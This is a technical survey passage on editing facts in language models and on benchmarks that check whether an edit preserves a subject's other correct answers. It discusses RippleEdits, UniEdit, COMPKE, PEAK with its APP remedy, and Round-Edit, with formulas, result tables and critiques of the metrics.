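
Naming the new object in the query makes the task easier in one way. In "The sibling of Prince which is not Nicholas Carminowe is", the exclusion comes after Prince's name, so it can't affect the key or the value that a ROME edit installed there. Later layers can still use the exclusion to suppress Carminowe's name, much as a model writing a list suppresses items it has already given. Tyka Nelson's name may then become the most likely answer, even if it had a probability of only 1% on the ordinary question. An edited model can therefore score 100% on preservation while almost always answering "Nicholas Carminowe" when asked for Prince's sibling.

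The same wording can make a failure ambiguous. If the model repeats "Nicholas Carminowe", it may have lost Tyka Nelson, or it may be unable to exclude a name that the edit made so probable. The filter removes models that couldn't handle the exclusion before the edit, but Carminowe was an unlikely answer then. Asking for all of Prince's siblings before and after the edit and counting the old names that remain would at least distinguish losing one name from losing them all.

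### In-context editing

For in-context editing, Cohen and colleagues begin the prompt with a sentence such as "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince", followed by the test query. The edit lasts only as long as this sentence stays in the prompt. Because the method doesn't need access to the weights, they could also use it on GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), a closed model with 175 billion parameters.

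Nothing overwrites the value the model computes for Prince, so the information needed to answer "Tyka Nelson" is still available. The main risk is that the extra sentence interferes, for example by making the model repeat Carminowe's name. In the queries that Cohen and colleagues scored, GPT-3 always gave an old answer. If the random subset contained 220 such queries, a perfect score would rule out a failure rate above about 1.4% with 95% confidence. With only ten queries, it would rule out only rates above 26%.

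Still, this is an easy test for in-context editing. GPT-3 had already answered every scored query correctly, and the query excludes the one new fact in the prompt, so GPT-3 could pass by ignoring the sentence about Carminowe. Tests that require it to use the new fact were often harder. On the logical consequences of an edit, such as Prince becoming Carminowe's brother, GPT-3 scored 33.3% for recent edits and 31.0% for popular subjects. In a sample of 100 such queries, it declined to answer 49.

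We also can't credit the method alone for the 80-point difference between GPT-3 and GPT-2 XL on random subjects, since GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters. Cohen and colleagues left in-context editing of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J out of their results because at most 20% of the edits in each subset were testable. They applied both ROME and in-context editing to two other models. Averaged over all six kinds of test in RippleEdits, in-context editing beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

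### The one-to-many test in UniEdit

Few later benchmarks tested preservation. In *UniEdit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ten earlier benchmarks and found such a test in only two, RippleEdits and the biomedical benchmark CliKT. UniEdit contains 311,142 edits built from Wikidata facts in 25 fields. In one of its tests, 1-N Forgotten, the edited model should respond as the original model did when a prompt asks for objects other than the edited one.

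In the published example, the edit makes David Allman the discoverer of the transitional B cell. The test prompt names another discoverer, "The cell type discovered or invented by Michael P Cancro is", and the correct completion is "transitional B cell". This prompt avoids naming Allman, but it also reverses the fact by asking for the cell instead of the discoverer. A ROME edit is fitted to the cell's key, not Cancro's, so it may barely affect the answer. A model could pass this test and still be unable to name Cancro when asked who discovered the transitional B cell.

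The scoring is also lenient, because a response passes if each token of the expected object is among the model's five most probable tokens. A co-held answer can therefore drop from first to fifth without affecting the score. These tests also use the original model's response as the standard, whether or not it was right. In one example from another test, GPT-2 XL completes "The area of Cepheus is", a prompt about a constellation, with "a large, flat plain". ROME leaves this response unchanged, which counts in its favor.

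Chen and colleagues edited three models and combined all their tests for side effects into a locality score.

| Method | GPT-2 XL (%) | GPT-J (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 89.72 | 91.26 | 93.54 |
| ROME | 96.76 | 96.41 | 95.12 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.90 | 97.60 | 98.72 |
| GRACE | 99.99 | 99.97 | 99.97 |
| In-context editing (IKE) | 83.35 | 84.31 | 80.79 |

These scores also cover facts unrelated to the edit, so a method could score above 95% and still do badly on 1-N Forgotten. Even so, two of the results help to interpret RippleEdits. GRACE, which stores replacements for particular hidden representations, almost never disturbs other responses, but its edits hardly extend beyond the original wording. On GPT-2 XL, it answered 28.00% of the questions that depend on the new fact, compared with 28.04% for the unedited model.

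In-context editing has the lowest locality in UniEdit, although it preserved every tested answer for GPT-3. The two experiments use different prompts. IKE fills the context with as many worked examples as will fit, and GPT-2 XL sometimes copied parts of their format into its answers. UniEdit also compares the responses before and after the edit, so a change can count as damage even when the original answer was wrong. In-context editing protects what the model has stored because it leaves the weights unchanged, but a long prompt can still change what the model writes.

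AlphaEdit, a method from 2024, tries to protect old knowledge by restricting where the weights can change. It multiplies the proposed change Δ by a projection P that turns every protected key k₀ into zero, and therefore

(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀ + ΔPk₀ = Wk₀

The layer returns the same output as before for all protected keys. This works for facts about other subjects, and AlphaEdit's locality is higher than ROME's on two of the three models. Co-held answers can't be protected this way, because they depend on the key k, and the edit has to change the layer's output for k. If k were protected, (W + ΔP)k would equal Wk and the edit would have no effect at that layer. Any protection for Prince's other siblings would have to come from the choice of the new value.

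More recent methods score higher overall. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), a method called LightEdit averages 91.65 on UniEdit, the best result in that comparison. The average combines whether the edit worked, whether it generalized and whether other responses stayed the same, so it alone doesn't show whether LightEdit is better at preserving a fact's other correct answers.

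### Scoring whole answer sets in COMPKE

UniEdit excludes relations with several objects from the intermediate steps of its longer questions, so each of those steps has one answer. In *COMPKE*, Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025) allow whole answer sets at every step. They built 11,924 questions from 37 Wikidata relations, and their edits can add, delete and keep objects at the same time. They argue that earlier benchmarks mostly tested substitutions, although KnowEdit, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in their 2024 survey, also covers inserting and erasing facts.

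One question asks where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed. The edit changes the locations for *Christine* from {Los Angeles} to {San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York}. *Pacific Heights* was filmed in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so the correct answer changes from {Los Angeles} to {San Francisco, Los Angeles}.

Let A be the correct answer set for a question before the edit, A′ the correct set afterwards, and M′(q) the set of answers that the edited model gives. COMPKE has two main scores, each averaged over all questions:

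Augment = |M′(q) ∩ (A′ \ A)| / |A′ \ A|

Retain = |M′(q) ∩ (A′ ∩ A)| / |A′ ∩ A|

The first is the share of new answers the model gives, and the second is the share of continuing answers it gives. If a model names two of four continuing answers, its retain score for that question is 50%, whereas RippleEdits would count the same result as a full success.

Neither formula penalizes wrong answers. A model that answers the film question with "San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York" gets 100% on both scores, although *Pacific Heights* wasn't filmed in New York. Both scores also stay the same if the model keeps giving an answer that the edit deleted. An F1 score would penalize both mistakes.

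Edited models sometimes give the new answers to related questions where not all of them are correct. Cheng and colleagues used MEMIT to edit Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, so that it would list the Wharton School and the University of Cambridge as the schools Ted Schroeder attended. When asked which schools he and Laurene Powell Jobs both attended, the model gave both names, but only Wharton was correct. The researchers attribute much of MEMIT's apparent success on this model to the model repeating the edited list in response to any related question.

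The paper compared ROME and MEMIT with MeLLo and PokeMQA, which store the edited facts outside the model and retrieve them when they seem relevant to a question. The table gives results for four of the five models.

| Model and method | Augment, 1 edit (%) | Retain, 1 edit (%) | Retain, 100 edits (%) | Retain, 3,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 22.82 | 25.09 | 7.98 | 0.98 |
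| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 29.40 | 27.72 | 24.80 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MeLLo | 17.78 | 13.38 | 17.32 | 12.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ROME | 7.44 | 24.84 | 1.14 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 4.90 | 33.22 | 29.27 | 29.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MeLLo | 14.06 | 17.95 | 17.84 | 14.17 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, MeLLo | 49.21 | 44.88 | 44.09 | 38.58 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, PokeMQA | 23.20 | 25.15 | 23.28 | 22.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MeLLo | 22.07 | 25.19 | 23.62 | 22.14 |
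| GPT-4o-mini, PokeMQA | 36.60 | 42.33 | 41.35 | 35.02 |

(The abstract credits MeLLo with an average of 39.47% on GPT-4o-mini, which is PokeMQA's average in the results, so one of the two attributions is wrong.)

No method in the table retains even half of the continuing answers, but these scores don't measure the share that survived an edit. Cheng and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct could recall, so the smaller open models may have been unable to recall some of the old answers even before editing. A model may also recall all the filming locations but fail to identify the ones two films share. Retain scores for the unedited models would help separate these failures from damage caused by the edit.

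Llama-3.1-8B edited with MEMIT has the highest retain score of the open models in the table, 33.22%, but it gave only 4.90% of the new answers. Both scores stay almost level from 100 to 3,000 edits. Most edits probably had little effect, and the model kept giving its old answers. RippleEdits avoids counting failed edits as preservation by scoring only edits that worked.

The sharp declines for ROME, and for MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B, probably reflect general damage to the model. Cheng and colleagues report that models edited with these methods often became incoherent at 100 edits or more. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B produced mostly gibberish after 100 MEMIT edits. A model in that state can't give the old answers, even if the new ones didn't displace them.

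COMPKE's edit requests also contain the complete new answer set, whereas an append names only the answers being added. The edit for *Christine* names Los Angeles as well as San Francisco and New York, so MeLLo can retrieve Los Angeles from the stored edit, and MEMIT can write it into the model again. If the request named only San Francisco, the model would have to produce Los Angeles from what it knew before the edit.

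## Additivity: do the right answers still outrank the wrong ones?

After an edit adds a sibling for Prince, a model can still name Tyka Nelson when a question excludes the new sibling, but rank wrong names above hers when the question doesn't. Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024) tested questions without the exclusion in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, using a benchmark called PEAK (Perturbation Evaluation of Appending Knowledge). They append one object to a set of correct answers, then compare the probabilities of the old answers with those of a list of wrong ones. An edit has additivity if the old answers keep their probability and still rank above the wrong ones.

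### Appends with lists of right and wrong answers

PEAK has two datasets. PEAK-CF contains 1,962 counterfactual appends, which add a false object to a true list from Wikidata. The researchers chose its 32 relations by hand because each allows several objects. PEAK-T contains 993 real changes that happened after the tested models were trained, such as the addition of China to the countries that have hosted the Winter Olympics. On average, an edit comes with about 13.5 existing correct answers in PEAK-CF and 7.8 in PEAK-T.

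Many of the relations run from a maker to the things made, as in "Which books have been written by {}?". Asking in this direction gives long answer sets, because an author can have dozens of books, while a book usually has one author or a few. The plural wording also avoids a weakness of CounterFact, whose question about "the twin city of Lyon" seems to call for only one answer.

Ma and colleagues used two kinds of wrong answer, both of the same type as the new object. Hard wrong answers are directly linked to the new object in Wikidata, while random ones are not. If the new object is a person, for example, a hard wrong answer is another person directly linked to them.

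They then filtered both lists using the unedited model. They dropped correct answers whose probability was below a threshold, since an edit can't erase knowledge the model didn't have, and dropped every wrong answer that outranked a remaining correct one. Before the edit, then, every remaining right answer outranks every remaining wrong one. If a wrong answer outranks a right one afterward, the edit caused the change, at least on the prompts the filter covered.

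### Forgetting and noise

Let o₁, …, o_N be the old correct answers and f₁, …, f_M the wrong ones, with P for probabilities before the edit and P′ for those after it. Two of the scores concern rank. The ranking forgetting factor, RFF, is roughly the share of correct answers that are less probable than the most probable wrong answer:

RFF = Σᵢ σ(P′(oᵢ)) · 1[P′(oᵢ) < max P′(f)] / Σᵢ σ(P′(oᵢ))

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The ranking noise factor, RNF, is roughly the share of wrong answers that are more probable than the least probable correct answer:

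RNF = Σⱼ σ(P′(fⱼ)) · 1[P′(fⱼ) > min P′(o)] / Σⱼ σ(P′(fⱼ))

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is meant to give more probable answers more weight, but it has little effect because it ranges only from 0.5 to 0.73 for probabilities between 0 and 1. When all the old answers have probabilities below 5%, their weights differ by less than 3%, so both factors are close to unweighted shares.

Two further scores compare total probability before and after the edit, for correct answers (CPC) and for wrong ones (FPC):

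CPC = Σᵢ P′(oᵢ) / Σᵢ P(oᵢ)

FPC = Σⱼ P′(fⱼ) / Σⱼ P(fⱼ)

The additive forgetting factor, AFF, and the additive noising factor, ANF, combine rank with probability:

AFF = 1 − (1 − RFF) × min{1, CPC}

ANF = 1 − (1 − RNF) × min{1, 1/FPC}

AFF and ANF both run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. AFF rises when correct answers lose probability or fall below a wrong answer. ANF rises when wrong answers gain probability or climb above a correct one.

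The ranking factors depend heavily on a single answer. Suppose an edit keeps 12 of 13 correct answers above every wrong answer but drops the thirteenth below them all. RFF is then 8%, but RNF is 100%, because every wrong answer now outranks the lowest-ranked correct one. An ANF near 100% therefore doesn't mean that the wrong answers have overtaken most of the right ones. The share of right–wrong pairs in which the wrong answer ranks higher would be a steadier measure.

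Ma and colleagues also loosened the usual efficacy test for edits that append an answer. The new object only has to be more probable than the least probable of the old correct answers, rather than more probable than the answer it replaces.

### What ROME did to the lists

ROME does very well on PEAK-CF by the older tests, but its additivity scores are very poor. On LLaMA-2 7B (2023), its efficacy is 99.69% and its locality, measured on unrelated questions, is 94.40%. The table gives results for all five editors that Ma and colleagues tested on that model, including KN, which looks for individual neurons that express a fact and changes their weights.

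| Editor, LLaMA-2 7B | Efficacy (%) | Locality (%) | AFF, hard (%) | ANF, hard (%) | AFF, random (%) | ANF, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.27 | 68.48 | 74.51 | 60.62 | 64.22 | 38.72 |
| KN | 46.67 | 66.16 | 45.63 | 40.51 | 43.72 | 35.64 |
| MEND | 95.22 | 47.47 | 35.39 | 33.51 | 21.16 | 14.61 |
| MEMIT | 99.95 | 92.12 | 94.26 | 84.14 | 86.03 | 53.61 |
| ROME | 99.69 | 94.40 | 93.05 | 82.47 | 83.80 | 52.25 |

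ROME scored somewhat better on GPT-2 XL, with an AFF of 87.44% and an ANF of 69.80% against hard wrong answers.

MEND forgets least, but it damages other facts the most, so it isn't a good way to protect existing answers such as Prince's siblings. Its locality is 47.47% on LLaMA-2 and 42.46% on GPT-2 XL, which means the new object becomes more probable than the right answer on more than half of the unrelated questions. On the real-world appends, its locality is only 8.78% for GPT-2 XL and 10.05% for GPT-J, so it pushes the new object into nearly every answer.

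Some low scores also reflect failed edits, because PEAK averages over all edits, whereas RippleEdits scored only the successful ones. MEMIT's AFF rises from 51.49% on GPT-2 XL to 94.26% on LLaMA-2, but its efficacy also rises, from 72.90% to 99.95%, so this comparison is weak support for Ma and colleagues' conclusion that larger models suffer more. Comparing the two sizes of LLaMA-2 is a cleaner test. ROME's AFF is practically the same for both, at 93.05% with 7 billion parameters and 93.09% with 13 billion, while its ANF rises slightly, from 82.47% to 84.93%.

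Real-world appends generally do less damage. On GPT-2 XL, the only model tested on both datasets, ROME's AFF falls from 87.44% on PEAK-CF to 57.65% on PEAK-T, and its ANF falls from 69.80% to 33.84%. ANF is lower on PEAK-T for all five editors, but AFF is higher for fine-tuning (80.44% vs. 78.86%) and KN (50.85% vs. 44.71%).

Ma and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers in PEAK-T are less closely related to the new object, which is unfamiliar to the model. The length of the lists may also matter, because PEAK-CF has more answers per edit, with 12.3 hard wrong ones against 7.9 in PEAK-T. In longer lists, the weakest right answer is likely to be weaker and the strongest wrong answer stronger, so a wrong answer is more likely to overtake a right one even if the edit disturbs each answer equally.

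### How much of the forgetting is just lower probability?

In the earlier example, Ana speaks English, French and Spanish, an append adds German, and Dutch is the only wrong answer on the list. The table applies the two scores to that example's invented probabilities and to two milder edits that raise only German's logit.

| German's probability after the edit | Does Dutch overtake Spanish? | AFF | ANF |
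|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, level with Spanish | No | 7% | 0% |
| 29%, level with English | No | 28% | 0% |
| 96%, only German's logit rises | No | 96% | 0% |
| 96%, Dutch's logit rises too | Yes | 98% | 100% |

In the third row the order is intact, and the model could still list Ana's languages almost as well as before. But AFF is 96%, because English, French and Spanish together keep only 4% of their former probability. When Dutch then overtakes Spanish, AFF rises by only two points. An AFF above 90% could therefore come from an edit that reorders nothing, so we can infer little about the ranking from it. ANF separates the two cases completely.

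PEAK's efficacy test requires German only to pass Spanish, and at that point the old answers have lost 7% of their probability (first row). The rest of the 96% loss comes from raising German's probability further. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* describes this excess on questions that chain several facts, where edited models gave the new object an abnormally high probability even when it was not a plausible answer.

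The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much of ROME's AFF comes from lower probability alone. With c = min{1, CPC}, the formula splits into two parts:

AFF = (1 − c) + c × RFF

The first part is the loss of probability, and the second is the damage to the ranking. The loss of probability doesn't depend on which wrong answers the test uses, so it can't be larger than the lower of the two AFF scores, which is the one for random wrong answers. Whatever is left of the hard score must come from the ranking. (This assumes that both averages cover the same edits.)

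| ROME on | AFF, hard (%) | Due to lost probability, at most | Due to ranking, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, PEAK-CF | 93.05 | 83.80 | 9.25 |
| GPT-2 XL, PEAK-CF | 87.44 | 75.16 | 12.28 |
| GPT-2 XL, PEAK-T | 57.65 | 36.05 | 21.60 |
| GPT-J, PEAK-T | 60.48 | 33.87 | 26.61 |

On LLaMA-2, then, lost probability could explain as much as nine tenths of the forgetting score. But the second part of the score understates the reordering, because it multiplies RFF by c and so shrinks when little probability is left. With c divided out and each edit weighted by the probability it kept, at least 57% of the old correct answers ended up below the strongest hard wrong answer.

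The table also shows that the old answers keep more probability than they would under simple rescaling. If the new object had 95% on every prompt and everything else shrank in proportion, AFF would be about 95%, but on PEAK-T it is around 60%. This is probably partly because the additivity scores include rewordings of the prompt, on which the new object is less dominant. The old answers may also have had little probability before the edit. A model that hasn't been trained to answer questions might follow "What are the host countries of Olympic Winter Games?" with a line break or another question. If the old answers together had only 3% before the edit, they could keep all 3% even after China reached 95%.

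ANF gives more direct evidence of reordering. Simple rescaling lowers the probability of every wrong answer without changing the order, so it gives an ANF of zero. ROME's ANF of 82.47% on LLaMA-2 can only come from wrong answers that gained probability or overtook a correct one.

Ma and colleagues also plotted the average probabilities for LLaMA-2 on PEAK-CF before and after editing. The correct answers lost a lot of probability and the hard wrong answers gained a lot, most of all with ROME and MEMIT. The random wrong answers changed far less, and MEND disturbed all of them least. The gain for hard wrong answers is important because it means the edit must have raised them along with the new object. In Ana's case, with German at 96%, Dutch's logit would have to rise by about 3.5 relative to the remaining words just to keep its probability at 1%.

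This fits the explanation that words with output vectors similar to the new object's rise with it. So does the gap between hard and random wrong answers, which is widest on the real-world appends, where ROME's ANF on GPT-J is 38.66% for hard wrong answers and 4.02% for random ones. The gap isn't proof, because the researchers chose the hard answers by their links in Wikidata, not by the similarity of their vectors. On LLaMA-2, even the random wrong answers have an ANF of 52.25%, which similarity to the new object can't fully explain. Each list has so many correct answers that a small disturbance may push the weakest one below an unrelated answer.

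### APP: adding the old answers to the loss

ROME's loss has terms only for the new object and the subject's general description. As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose Appending via Preservation and Prevention (APP), which adds three terms for the answers that the edit doesn't mention. For ROME, P_z again stands for the model with the trial vector z in place.

The first term asks for a margin between every correct answer and every hard wrong one:

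L₁ = average over i, j of max{0, 2 − log P_z(oᵢ | p) + log P_z(fⱼ | p)}

It is zero once each correct answer is at least e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as each wrong one. The second term is positive when a correct answer loses probability:

L₂ = average over i of max{0, log P(oᵢ | p) − log P_z(oᵢ | p)}

The third is positive when a wrong answer gains probability:

L₃ = average over j of max{0, log P_z(fⱼ | p) − log P(fⱼ | p)}

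ROME then searches for the z that minimizes its usual loss plus αL₁ + βL₂ + γL₃. Ma and colleagues chose the coefficients using a small validation set, with α = 0.5, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1 for ROME on LLaMA-2. ROME still computes the weight change with the same formula, but uses a different value v.

In Ana's case, simple rescaling to 96% leaves L₁ and L₃ at zero, but L₂ is about 3.2 because each old language has fallen by a factor of about 25. If Dutch rises too, L₁ becomes 1.9, but L₃ stays at zero because Dutch still ends below the 1% it started with.

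The new terms also conflict with the old one, since keeping English, French and Spanish at their original total of 75% would leave at most 25% for German. If z could produce any distribution, and we ignore the term for the subject's description, the total loss at β = 0.8 is lowest with German at 59%, English and French at 16% each, and Spanish at its original 10%. AFF would then be 45%, so even a perfect search would leave considerable forgetting by this measure. English would also lose its lead over French, because APP does nothing to preserve the order among correct answers.

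The table shows AFF and ANF against hard wrong answers, without and with APP.

| Model and data | Editor | AFF (%) | AFF with APP (%) | ANF (%) | ANF with APP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, PEAK-CF | ROME | 93.05 | 43.11 | 82.47 | 20.14 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, PEAK-CF | MEMIT | 94.26 | 38.83 | 84.14 | 17.41 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, PEAK-CF | Fine-tuning | 74.51 | 68.44 | 60.62 | 49.62 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, PEAK-CF | MEND | 35.39 | 32.55 | 33.51 | 29.73 |
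| LLaMA-2 13B, PEAK-CF | ROME | 93.09 | 42.08 | 84.93 | 23.09 |
| GPT-2 XL, PEAK-CF | ROME | 87.44 | 40.45 | 69.80 | 31.60 |
| GPT-J, PEAK-T | ROME | 60.48 | 31.56 | 38.66 | 17.15 |
| GPT-J, PEAK-T | MEND | 24.73 | 26.38 | 16.82 | 17.05 |

ROME and MEMIT improve much more with APP than fine-tuning does, and their edits still work. On LLaMA-2 7B, ROME's efficacy with APP is 100%, and its locality rises from 94.40% to 96.22%. However, its success on reworded prompts falls from 97.74% to 94.24%, and on GPT-2 XL from 94.05% to 87.17%. MEND, which can use only the first of APP's terms, gains little on LLaMA-2 and nothing on GPT-J. The published figures for MEND with APP on GPT-2 XL are identical for PEAK-T and PEAK-CF, so one set is probably a copying error. APP can't be applied to KN, which has no loss to add terms to.

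An ablation on LLaMA-2 and PEAK-CF removed one term at a time. Every removal worsened the scores, and removing the margin term L₁ worsened them most.

Ma and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, giving ROME all the correct answers as targets without any wrong ones, which brought AFF to 50.27% and ANF to 64.91%. Compared with plain ROME on LLaMA-2, this achieves most of APP's improvement in forgetting (43 of 50 points) but little of its improvement in noise (18 of 62). Raising the probability of the right answers evidently doesn't keep the probability of nearby wrong ones low, so the loss has to include some wrong answers as well.

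APP trains on the same old correct answers and hard wrong answers that the test scores, which weakens the evaluation. Two results suggest that the benefit extends beyond those answers. APP never uses the random wrong answers, yet adding it to ROME on LLaMA-2 lowers the ANF for them from 52.25% to 13.74%. The researchers also let APP use 0, 1, 3, 5 or all of the correct and wrong answers. Both scores improved as the number grew, and a few answers already helped considerably. If the test still covered the full lists, as it seems to have done, protecting some of an author's books also protects some of the others.

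### The price of a list

To use APP, someone has to know the answers that the edit should leave alone, which is a lot to ask of a person who only wants to add a sister to Prince's siblings. Set replacement requires more, since leaving an answer off the list amounts to a request to delete it. With APP, a partial list still helps, but the missing answers get only indirect protection.

The list of wrong answers is more dangerous when the data are incomplete. PEAK-T's published example, which appends China to the hosts of the Winter Olympics, includes Japan and Russia among the hard wrong answers, although Japan hosted the Games in 1972 and 1998 and Russia in 2014. If the list were used unfiltered, L₁ would push both countries below the recorded hosts, and L₃ would penalize any increase in their probability. APP would then train the model to forget correct answers, and the resulting drop in ANF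 would count as an improvement. The filter removes a wrong answer only if the unedited model ranks it above the lowest-ranked correct one, so it would catch only some of these mistakes.

A developer without a database could prompt the unedited model for a list of answers. This would cover the answers the model has learned, including any that Wikidata lacks, but it would also protect the model's mistakes.

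APP also makes each edit require more computation. On PEAK-CF, the search has to compute probabilities for about 26 answers besides the new object at every step. This is hardly a problem for a single edit, but it adds up over thousands.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are based on probabilities, which don't fully determine the text a model writes. When asked for a list, a model with an AFF of 43% might produce all the old answers or only some of them, and only a test of generated answers can show which.

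Later papers cite PEAK but add little to its results. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) groups it with methods that limit damage to neighboring knowledge, and *ALOE* (2026), a paper on low-rank edits, also cites it. Published AFF and ANF scores for models newer than LLaMA-2 are hard to find.

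## Restoring an answer and replacing a whole answer set

To undo a mistaken edit to a functional relation, it is enough to restore the old answer. For a one-to-many relation, the other correct answers should also return to their earlier state. Li and colleagues, whose Coverage Edit test replaced one new answer with another, also tested the effect of a second edit that changes an answer back.

### A round trip

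Their Round-Edit test takes a correct answer o₁ and a false object o*, and makes two edits in a row:

(s, r, o₁ → o*), then (s, r, o* → o₁)

It is hard to say exactly how probable each old answer should be after an append, but a round trip restores the original facts, so the probabilities should match the original model's. Li and colleagues use "knowledge distortion" to mean a change in how the model divides its probability among the correct answers.

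To measure it, they rescale the probabilities of the correct answers to sum to 1. Let p be the result for the original model and q the result after both edits. The distortion score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

D = ½ D_KL(p ‖ m) + ½ D_KL(q ‖ m)

D is zero if the two distributions are the same, and with natural logarithms it can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The published scores go up to 16, so they are presumably in hundredths.

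The ignore rate is the share of correct answers other than o₁ that became less probable:

IR = Σ 1[P′(o) < P(o)] / (|O| − 1), summed over all o in O except o₁

The failure rate is the share of cases in which the ignore rate is above 50%.

Suppose a round trip of two edits replaces English with Dutch as one of Ana's languages, then changes it back. Before the edits, the model gave English a probability of 40%, French 25%, Spanish 10% and German 2%. The table shows four invented outcomes.

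| After the round trip | Distortion (hundredths) | Ignore rate |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities as before | 0 | 0% |
| All four languages at half their former probability | 0 | 100% |
| English at 96%, everything else rescaled | 16.1 | 100% |
| English, French and Spanish at 32% each, German near 0% | 4.2 | 33% |

The distortion score does not reflect a loss that affects all correct answers equally, as in the second row. The ignore rate counts every drop, however small. Both scores are much worse for the third row than for the last, even though the model in the third row could still list Ana's languages in the right order, while in the last row it has practically lost German as an answer.

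### Results for five editors

Li and colleagues took subjects with fewer than ten correct answers from Wikidata and built two sets of 2,500 cases. In the easy set, the answer to be restored is close in meaning to the other correct answers. For example, the answer to restore for where James J. Lovelace was educated is the United States Army Command and General Staff College, and the others include the United States Military Academy and the Naval War College. In the hard set, the answer to be restored is further from the others in meaning. For example, Uri Avnery received five awards, including the Sokolov Award, which the first edit replaces with Hero of the Mongolian People's Republic and which must then be restored.

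The last row for each model shows MEMIT combined with Multi-Label Edit, a remedy that writes several correct answers together.

| Model and editor | Success, hard (%) | Distortion, easy | Distortion, hard | Ignore rate, easy (%) | Ignore rate, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 90.06 | 6.47 | 11.38 | 74.47 | 80.83 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 80.50 | 6.48 | 9.73 | 87.86 | 90.56 |
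| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99.86 | 7.78 | 14.86 | 67.41 | 74.38 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 88.12 | 5.94 | 10.29 | 49.98 | 53.38 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT + Multi-Label Edit | 86.64 | 3.05 | 2.67 | 4.66 | 2.67 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 9.59 | 16.12 | 96.43 | 97.48 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 99.12 | 8.55 | 14.35 | 90.96 | 87.64 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.80 | 6.91 | 13.95 | 67.35 | 78.98 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.72 | 6.44 | 13.50 | 56.91 | 72.03 |
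| GPT-J, MEMIT + Multi-Label Edit | 80.34 | 2.11 | 2.72 | 2.48 | 3.84 |

(The failure rates are all within five points of the ignore rates.)

Li and colleagues conclude from the ignore and failure rates that ROME and MEMIT disturb the other answers less than fine-tuning and MEND do. The distortion scores support this on GPT-J, but on GPT-2 XL, ROME has the highest distortion of any method in both splits. ROME lowers the probability of fewer other answers on that model, but changes the relative probabilities of the correct answers more.

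If an edit only raised the probability of o₁ and rescaled everything else, the ignore rate would be 100%. ROME's rates are 67% to 79%, so a fifth to a third of the co-held answers kept their probability or gained some. Li and colleagues attribute this to similarity in meaning, which would also explain why ROME and MEMIT do better on the easy split. Shared words may contribute too, since the names of two of Lovelace's schools begin with "United States" and an edit that makes those words more probable is likely to raise the probability of both.

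### Is the damage irreversible?

Li and colleagues describe the distortion as potentially irreversible, but for ROME the earlier algebra suggests otherwise. Two successive edits with the same key k produce the same matrix as a single edit with the second value, v₂. If v₂ equals the original output Wk, that matrix is the original W. A developer who had saved Wk before the first edit could therefore restore the matrix exactly. But ROME searches for a value that makes o₁ about 95% probable, even if the original model gave it only 40%. Most of the distortion probably comes from that target, not from information lost in the first edit. Testing this would require a control that raises o₁ in the original model with a single edit.

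Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide indirect support in a later survey, *Editing the Mind of Giants*. They ran the Round-Edit test on GPT-J with in-context editing and report a distortion of 13.43 and an ignore rate of 73.53%, close to ROME's scores on the hard split. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged, so scores this large can arise without any damage to stored knowledge.

They also tested SERAC, which keeps edits in a separate memory. A classifier checks whether a question concerns a stored edit, and if it does, a second model answers. SERAC had a success rate of 50.14%, a distortion of only 3.78, and an ignore rate of 99.62%. The second model seems to have answered and given nearly all the correct objects less probability, in roughly the original proportions. Hsueh and colleagues suggest instead that the classifier failed to apply most edits. This is less likely, because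 the original model would then have answered most questions with unchanged probabilities, and the ignore rate would have been close to zero.

### Removing an edit without knowing the old answer

Round-Edit requires knowing which answer to restore. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* tries to recover it from the edited weights alone. The method uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size. A ROME update has rank one and can be large enough to dominate this sum. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component was almost parallel to the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

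Removing the largest components therefore removes much of the edit. The researchers tested this on 310 single edits from CounterFact. The model's next token returned to the original for up to 94.5% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. The new object disappeared more often than the old one came back. These percentages depend only on the top token, so an edit counts as reversed if the model again gives Beirut as Lyon's twin city, even if it has not recovered Frankfurt and Milan.

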